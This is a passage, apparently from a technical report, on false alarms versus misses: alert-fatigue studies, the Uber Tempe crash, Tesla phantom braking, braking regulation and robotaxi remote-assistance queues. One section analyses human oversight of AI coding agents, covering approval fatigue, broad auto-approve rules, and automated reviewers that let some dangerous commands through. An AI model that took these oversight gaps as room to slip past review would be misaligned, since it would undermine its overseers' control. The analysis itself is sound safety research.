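Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if at all. Another is that the false-alarm-prone system interrupted the students nine times as often as the miss-prone one. The result covers only performance on these two tasks, so it does not justify accepting more missed floods in exchange for fewer needless stops. The students also saw after every trial whether they had been right, whereas an operator who never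 hears about the misses may put too much trust in a detector that rarely sounds an alarm.

False alarms don't always harm a person's other work. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that as false alerts became more common, student pilots complied with alerts less but did better on a task similar to flying. This is probably because ignoring an alarm leaves more attention for other tasks than checking it does.

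### Where the 70% figure comes from

A 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon is the source of an often-quoted rule that an alarm system must be about 70% reliable to be worth having. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management* how the review arrived at it. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or hurt, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

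Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the United States aviation regulator, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their crossing point was 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies they analysed found any harm, and without those two there would have been no crossing point. Both came from one research group using similar tasks.

Reliability here means the share of all events that the system classifies correctly, including the uneventful ones. By this definition, the delivery robot's detector, which has a 1% false-positive rate, is 99% reliable even though nearly all its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% reliable. The 70% figure is therefore almost no use for judging a detector for rare dangers.

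Rein and colleagues also looked for a cut-off in precision, but found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and performance. In one of the studies they included, students searching a display did better with an aid when 23% of its alarms were true, whereas the false-alarm-prone system that Dixon and colleagues tested had a precision of 56% and made performance much worse.

### Alerts that controllers can check

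Air traffic controllers see an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close within the next two or three minutes. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. They found no sign that false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more aircraft coming too close. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

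Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. The early responses also show that controllers weren't depending on the alert. They were already watching both aircraft on radar, so a false alert did little harm and a true one often confirmed what they knew. The finding may not apply to people who learn of a danger only from the alarm.

Estimates of how many alerts are unnecessary also depend on the definition. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances, based partly on how often controllers responded. This method could count a valid alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it, so the estimates can't show whether ignoring alerts is safe.

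Much of the difference between these studies is explained by whether people could check the alarms. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had no evidence beyond the alarm, and many came to ignore it. Controllers had good evidence in view. The students with the hard-to-read gauge were in between, and they mostly reached the right answer on true alarms but took longer. Being able to check can therefore lead people to respond slowly instead of ignoring alarms, which is an improvement for a robot waiting on a pavement but not for a car in traffic.

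How people respond probably also depends on whether they understand why an alarm went off. An air traffic controller can see that two aircraft were converging and that one has since turned away. The alert was unnecessary, but it made sense, so it gives the controller no reason to doubt the next one. A false alarm with no visible cause is harder to learn from. This explanation is less certain because none of these experiments separated understanding an alarm from being able to check it.

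Many novelty detectors output only a single number, which doesn't explain an alarm or give the operator a way to check it. An operator can guess why a robot stopped beside a new mural, but if it stops on an ordinary stretch of pavement, they can't tell whether the score came from glare or a failing wheel. Engineers could display the unusual readings next to the most similar scene from training, so that the operator has something to check.

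### Warnings that drivers switch off

Drivers can turn off some warnings permanently. In 2016, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety inspected 184 Hondas that owners had brought to two Virginia dealerships for servicing. All had both a forward collision warning and a lane departure warning. Automotive Fleet's *Many Drivers Turn Off Lane Departure Warning* (2016) reports that only one car had the collision warning switched off, but two-thirds had the lane warning off.

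The same owners therefore kept one system and rejected the other, which suggests that they didn't dislike warnings in general. Nuisance alarms are a plausible reason, but inspecting parked cars can't establish why their owners changed a setting. A driver who deliberately changes lanes without signalling can set off the same warning as one who drifts. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016) had to separate the two cases when they analysed warnings in General Motors cars for *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*.

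People can also change their behaviour to avoid an alarm. In *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test*, Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues (2010) lent each of 108 drivers a car with four kinds of crash warning for six weeks. With the warnings on, drivers signalled more often and left their lane less. Afterwards, 72% said they would like such a system in their own car. Opinions after a six-week loan are weaker evidence than what owners do with their own settings, but the change in signalling suggests that a warning can be useful even when there is no danger.

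### Approving a coding agent's requests

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before any action outside set limits, so a permission request works like an alarm with a very low threshold. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's agent. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer rejected seven of the 720. If those seven were the only ones worth stopping, about 99% of the interruptions would have been false alarms.

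Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe, so high approval doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Anthropic contrasts this high approval with the 39% of the agent's proposed plans that users reject, but people may reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as preferring a different approach.

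In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quicker and less careful ones. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

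Users also switch the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Nearly half of users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had approved every command that begins with "python". That rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

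An automated check reduces the number of interruptions, but it also makes errors. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check of whatever the filter flagged cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through, measured on only 52 real cases, rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which is more realistic when they have fewer requests to read.

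### Is there a tolerable rate?

No single level of precision fits all these results. Manzey and colleagues found that responses increased sharply when precision rose from 50% to 70%. They also cite an experiment by Getty and co-workers in which people responded promptly at 39% and slowly at 25%. Controllers coped when 53% of alerts were true. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, add that the best threshold depends on how users weigh misses against false alarms, and that no guidance exists beyond assuming users weigh the two equally.

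Precision also doesn't measure how often alarms occur. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African airspace were false. That share is worse than the San Francisco hospital's, but the alerts came only about once a day. Controllers had time to examine each one, though they may have had little reason to expect it to be real.

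Guidance for industrial control rooms, such as EEMUA 191 and ISA 18.2, includes targets for the number of alarms per operator in a given time. Such a limit is easier to apply than a limit on precision, because nobody needs to know which alarms were true. The limit should cover all the robots that one operator watches. If the operator can handle 12 calls an hour and watches 20 robots, each robot can call once every 100 minutes on average. For the CUSUM detector described earlier, reducing false alarms from one an hour to one every 100 minutes delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by only about a tenth of a second.

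An operator with a manageable workload may still miss a real danger. Engineers can measure how often this happens by occasionally staging a danger, as Anthropic did, and recording whether the operator catches it. The measured rate can replace the guess about operator errors in the earlier cost calculation, where a question cost £0.20, a needless stop £1 and a miss £10,000. At those costs, unless the operator catches more than about 20% of real dangers, asking is never the cheapest choice, whatever the probability of danger. If the robot's operator caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, the robot should stop or carry on without asking.

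## Braking for nothing and failing to brake: the Tempe crash and phantom braking

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking because of concern about false alarms. During that second, the car relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking down at her phone.

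The opposite error is phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there. Automatic braking systems detect known hazards, such as cars and pedestrians, so they are not strictly novelty detectors. But their designers face the same choice between false alarms and misses, and accident investigators and regulators have documented the results.

### Labels that kept changing

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a dry road with street lighting. Radar detected the woman 5.6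 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
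| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software used an object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its label to predict where it would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

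After most changes of label, the software therefore predicted that the woman would stand still. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because Uber had not programmed it to assign that goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the label stayed the same.

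She crossed most of the next lane, which was 13.6 feet wide, in roughly two and a half seconds. If the software had kept her positions, they alone would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's path. The software planned 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

The label "other" was the closest thing in this system to a novelty alarm. It marked an object that the sensors had detected but the software could not identify, which would be a good reason for caution. Uber's software ignored such an object unless it was already in the car's path. The repeated changes of label were another sign of something unfamiliar, but the only effect the NTSB describes is that they erased the woman's tracking history.

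### One second of suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than the software's limits allowed. The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, a car that isn't yet braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit.

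In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this action suppression and told investigators that without it, false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

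Accounts of the crash often misstate when the operator was alerted and when the emergency began. The operator received no alert when suppression began, only when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The often-quoted figure of 1.3 seconds for the start of the emergency comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, and the final report gives 1.2. The car slowed from 43.2 to 39.0 mph in that time, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

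Action suppression is a persistence rule like those described earlier. The software's labels were so unstable that it probably produced many brief false alarms for the rule to filter out. But during the wait, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres it had left.

The wait also made the next step in Uber's design almost useless. To stop before reaching the woman, the car needed to decelerate at about 8.4 metres per second squared when suppression began and about 46 when it ended, far more than any car's brakes can produce. If a situation already exceeds the braking limits, waiting a second makes it worse unless the hazard moves away or was never there. The software would therefore hardly ever have braked hard in a real emergency with an inattentive operator.

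The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable while a system is in development. It is more critical of combining suppression with the rule against braking hard just to make a collision less severe.

### How fast the car would have been going

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what immediate braking would have achieved. They put the car about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. If a car starts at speed u and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by

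v² = u² − 2ad.

With u at 19.3 metres per second (43.2 mph) and a at 7 metres per second squared, v is about 7.8 metres per second, or 17.5 mph. The table compares this speed with the speeds for other ways of braking. Its ranges cover both braking that starts from zero and braking that adds to the slowdown already under way.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at the point of impact |
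|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 30 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17.5 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the most the car could manage on that road | stops about 1.6 metres short |

The last row is too optimistic because real brakes take time to build up force. If they had no effect for the first 0.2 seconds, the car would still have been going about 14 mph.

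Removing suppression alone would have lowered the impact speed by only 4 to 9 mph. The jerk limit mattered at least as much, because the car would have been close to the woman before it braked hard. To stop within both limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

An impact at 17.5 mph has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph, yet Uber's rule counted both as equally bad because both were collisions. Braking at a constant 7 metres per second squared would also have made the car reach the pedestrian's path about 0.4 seconds later, by which time she would have walked roughly another 0.7 metres. The damage to the car was slightly towards the side she was walking to, so with that delay the car might have struck her only a glancing blow or missed her.

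Uber could also have made the car brake partly while the software checked the hazard. If the car had braked at 3 metres per second squared during the check and then at 7, the impact speed would have been about 32 mph, assuming the brakes responded at once. A false alarm would have slowed the car by about 7 mph, which is unpleasant for anyone following closely but much less dangerous than an emergency stop.

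### A backup who wasn't watching

The missing alert probably made little difference. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US standard for automatic braking, has the driver press the pedal about one second after the warning in tests that include manual braking. With that delay, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have led to braking 0.2 seconds before impact and a collision at about 36 mph. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it.

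A backup operator therefore had to notice the danger before the software did. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. This operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and the final glance lasted about five seconds.

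The NTSB attributes such behaviour partly to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. The agency writes that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. She would have learned from almost all of those trips that nothing happens when she looks away.

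Uber had evidence that its human backup was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, even though supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one.

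A designer who delays an automatic response has to account for the operator's error rate. If operators look away a third of the time, they will be looking away when about a third of emergencies begin, and probably more if long quiet stretches make them careless. Uber's rule would have been easier to defend with two alert people in the car, although even they would have had to act without a warning.

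Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, another possible backup, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. According to the two companies, the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. In the simulations, Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was at about the top of the speed range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a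 dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

Volvo's warning would also have come early enough to be useful. An operator who braked fully one second after it would have needed about 21 metres to stop and would have had about 28 metres available.

### The other causes, and what Uber changed

The probable cause of the crash, according to the NTSB, was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, not fear of false alarms. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes, and traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

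Suppression isn't on that list by name, although according to the findings, the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Braking in that situation was one of several protections that Uber had removed or weakened, and any of the others might have prevented the death or made the impact less severe.

The software also lost 4.4 seconds between first detecting the woman and recognising an emergency, far more than the one second it lost to suppression. Uber later simulated the same scenario with software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than four seconds before impact, which prevented the simulated collision.

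That version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could give pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had also made these changes:

- The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
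- Volvo's warning and braking stayed on, after Uber changed its radar frequency and the companies agreed which system's commands took priority.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber shortened the suppression period in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that suppression had become unnecessary, perhaps because more stable tracking produced fewer false emergencies. But Uber was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop. At 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, so fewer situations require sudden hard braking at the lower speed. The result doesn't show how many false alarms the new software would have raised at the speed of the Tempe crash.

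### Phantom braking and the Tesla inquiry

A car that brakes too readily may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. One would expect needless braking to cause crashes like these, but rear-end crashes are common anyway, and the NTSB's figures don't show how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

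The best-known complaints about phantom braking concern Tesla. In 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in the Model 3 and Model Y. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed the inquiry on 2 July 2026. The agency had received 300 reports by the time the inquiry opened, compared with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

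NHTSA gave the fall in reports and the low demonstrated hazard as its reasons. The cars stayed in their lanes and didn't slow down enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates meant to fix the problem.

The reports are counts of complaints, so they can't be converted into a rate of phantom braking. The 45 reports in 2024 amount to one for every 15,000 cars. If drivers reported one event in ten, there were 450 events that year. If they reported one in 1,000, there were 45,000, or about one for every 15 cars. Nobody knows which is closer, because most drivers who feel their car brake for no reason probably don't report it to a government agency.

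The share of events that drivers report can also change over time. People are more likely to complain when a problem is new or in the news, and some will get used to it or stop using the feature that causes it. The distance driven can change as cars age. The two counts also cover different periods, since the 300 reports had built up before the inquiry opened and the three from 2026 cover only half a year.

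Still, the counts fell steeply, from 45 to 19 and then to an annual pace of about six. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of a driver reporting an event would have had to fall more than sevenfold in two years. It is more plausible that phantom braking became less common, though perhaps by less than the counts fell.

A fall in false braking doesn't show that the system improved overall. Tesla could have made its software better at telling real hazards from harmless objects, which would reduce false braking without causing more misses. It could also have raised the threshold for braking, which would cause more misses. Complaints about unexpected braking would fall in both cases. To determine which happened, a regulator would need Tesla's records of when the cars braked, the distance they drove, and a sample of crashes and near misses in which they didn't brake.

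### Two tests for false braking

In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The standard tests for both failing to brake and braking for nothing, but in very different ways.

In the tests for misses, a car approaches a stopped, slower or braking vehicle, or a pedestrian dummy, and must not touch it. When the vehicle ahead is stopped, testers can choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and up to 100 km/h if the driver does. Pedestrian tests take place in daylight and darkness. The system must also operate outside the tested range, at car speeds up to about 145 km/h when a vehicle is ahead and about 72 km/h when a pedestrian is.

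The standard has only two tests for false braking. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a page by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, briefly describes both. In one, the car drives towards a steel plate in its path, like those that cover holes during roadworks. The plate is 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, so it is harmless to drive over, but a large piece of metal can produce a strong radar reflection. In the other, the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path.

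The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that manual braking would produce. It can therefore brake gently for the plate and still pass. One second of braking at just under 0.25 g would slow it by about 5 mph.

These tests can catch a system that reliably brakes for steel plates or parked cars, but they show little about how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary use. A car that did this once every 5,000 miles would almost certainly pass both. The eCFR text also keeps the tests free of rain, fog, driving towards a low sun, and any bridge or sign over the road, so a system that mistook bridges for obstacles could still meet the standard. As with the staged dangers discussed earlier, passing shows only that the car can handle the cases the test designers anticipated.

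The standard also bars manufacturers from offering a switch that takes automatic braking below the required performance, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road settings. Drivers therefore can't respond to false braking by turning the system off, as many do with lane warnings, which gives manufacturers more reason to keep false braking rare. Another exception applies when a different active vehicle system would interfere with automatic braking, which is similar to the reason Uber gave for switching off Volvo's system.

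*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, also asks the public and the industry for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

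NHTSA's evidence for the delay concerns misses. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Making the systems more sensitive would probably increase false braking, so the two problems are hard to separate. The request for data suggests that NHTSA still lacks a good estimate of how often false braking happens.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes NHTSA's decision to extend the compliance deadline for the automatic emergency braking rule (*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, 2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group as calling it "an unnecessary delay." The group finds the decision especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic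 braking.

### Which error costs more

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which introduced the rule, estimates that it would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. If those figures are right, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths. The actual number is probably lower, because this assumes that carmakers could have met the original deadline and won't improve their systems before the new one.

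The same document cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that automatic braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25% to 27%. These estimates describe systems already on the road, which sometimes brake for nothing. But if the 50% figure counts only crashes in which the equipped car hit the one ahead, it leaves out those in which the equipped car was hit from behind because it braked needlessly.

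How much false braking would cancel the benefit depends on how often a needless hard stop injures somebody. If one in 1,000 does, about 24 million such stops a year would cause as many injuries as the rule is expected to prevent or reduce. Across the country's roughly 250 million cars and light trucks, that is about one stop per vehicle every ten years. If one in 100,000 injures somebody, each vehicle could brake needlessly about every five weeks before the injuries balanced.

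Both figures are guesses. The second may be more accurate for brief, mild braking of the kind Tesla owners reported, in which NHTSA found little hazard. An emergency stop on a motorway, with a lorry close behind, could be far worse than the first figure implies. A count of false activations is therefore of limited use without a record of how hard the car braked, for how long and what was behind it.

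The cost rule from earlier applies to a single braking decision. If a needless emergency stop does a hundredth as much harm as hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph, braking is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above about 1%. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the car can still brake effectively afterwards, which it couldn't in Tempe.

The threshold can also vary with the situation. On an empty road, needless braking does little harm, so a car could brake on weak evidence. With a vehicle close behind, it could require stronger evidence or begin with gentler braking. Uber's test car had two rear-facing radars and a lidar that covered every direction, so it already had the sensors needed to detect a vehicle close behind.

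## How often deployed robots and driverless cars ask for help

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, each car asks a remote operator for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about eight operators busy. If the cars ask ten times as often, the company needs more than 80.

As noted earlier, a question costs more when operators are busy, and the delays begin well before they are fully booked.

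### Why queues grow before operators run out

Let c be the number of operators, a the number that the requests would keep busy on average, and s the average time per request. If requests arrive independently and handling times vary randomly, the average wait is

C × s / (c − a),

where C is the chance that every operator is busy when a request arrives. With ten operators and 1,000 requests an hour, a is 8.33 and C is 0.49, so the average wait is 0.49 × 30/1.67, or about nine seconds. As a approaches c, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

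| Requests an hour | Share of operators' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9 seconds |
| 1,080 | 90% | 20 seconds |
| 1,140 | 95% | 50 seconds |
| 1,188 | 99% | 4.8 minutes |

Requests come unevenly, so short backlogs form even when the operators can handle the average rate. At 1,000 requests an hour, the ten operators could answer another 200, so they clear a backlog of ten in about three minutes. At 1,188 they could answer only 12 more, and the same backlog takes about 50 minutes to clear.

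A tenfold surge in requests overwhelms ten operators. The first 800 of the 1,000 cars stop within a quarter of an hour. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then about 880 cars are standing still, and each waits about 44 minutes. The other 120 make 1,200 requests an hour, the most that ten operators can answer.

Surges like this usually have a common cause, but the waiting-time formula holds only when requests are independent. If a power cut makes 500 cars ask for help within the same minute, ten operators need 25 minutes to answer them, even if no other car asks for help. Those 500 requests would add less than 0.01% to the year's total, so a company that planned staffing from annual averages would see no reason to prepare for them.

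### What Cruise and Waymo have published

Kyle Vogt, chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex urban areas, according to Gizmodo. The company added that an assistance session occurred every four to five miles. Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

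These figures are roughly consistent. If the cars averaged 10 mph, they took 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2% to 4% of that is between half a minute and just over a minute per session. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would be busy 30% to 80% of the time, and at the upper end could handle little extra demand. The figures don't show how many sessions were necessary, and Cruise said its cars often started them proactively.

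Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, publishes its remote assistance staffing but not how often its cars ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, less than half as many per vehicle as Cruise had.

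The ratio doesn't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If they needed a session every four to five miles, as Cruise's did, and each session lasted 30 seconds, they would keep 40 to 50 agents busy, so 70 could handle an average hour. Waymo's true rate may be far lower. In its reply to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but it withheld the numbers as trade secrets.

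A count of requests would also overstate how much people help. According to the same letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and some just check whether the car is clean or occupied. Waymo does publish the median transmission delay between car and agent, which is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. That excludes the time a request waits for an agent to read it, for which the letter gives only an average of "a matter of seconds".

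*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. One of them, Motional, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The drop shows that the cars got better at handling obstacles relative to other problems, but without the total number of interactions, we can't tell whether they ask for help less often.

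### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Lights were failing by noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help began to rise far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for replies. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m. and began parking or recalling the cars.

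*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car was in its way. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The emergency hotline was overloaded too, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to it, mostly on hold.

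| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | how many were there at once |
| More than 7,000 | dark lights that Waymo's cars crossed that day | how many crossings involved a request |
| 1,593 | stops of two minutes or more, logged as needing outside help | the cause, place and length of each stop |
| Over 96% | stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | how long it had blocked the road |
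| 42 | separate incidents with driverless cars reported to the city, against six a week earlier | incidents that busy staff didn't record |

The count of 7,000 crossings comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Dividing the 1,593 stops by this count would not give a failure rate, because Waymo says ordinary traffic and congestion caused some of the stops. Waymo and the city also differ on how often emergency workers had to move a car by hand. Waymo knew of two cases, and the city recorded at least four involving driverless cars.

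The filing doesn't give the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of agents on duty. If 70 agents were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered 8,400 an hour. If no other cars asked for help, each of the 829 cars would have had to ask about every six minutes to reach that limit. That could have happened in a district where a car reaches an unlit traffic light every minute or two. The limit was probably lower, because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type. Busy agents may not explain every delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which the cars may have needed to reach an agent.

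Most of the requests were probably nuisance alarms. A dark traffic light is unusual, but the cars already had a suitable rule for it. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. They became a problem when hundreds of cars reached dark traffic lights on one evening.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software fault (Fortune, 2025). That seems fair, although the rule for when to ask for help is part of the software, and someone has to revise it as the fleet grows.

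### Robots that ask a person to choose

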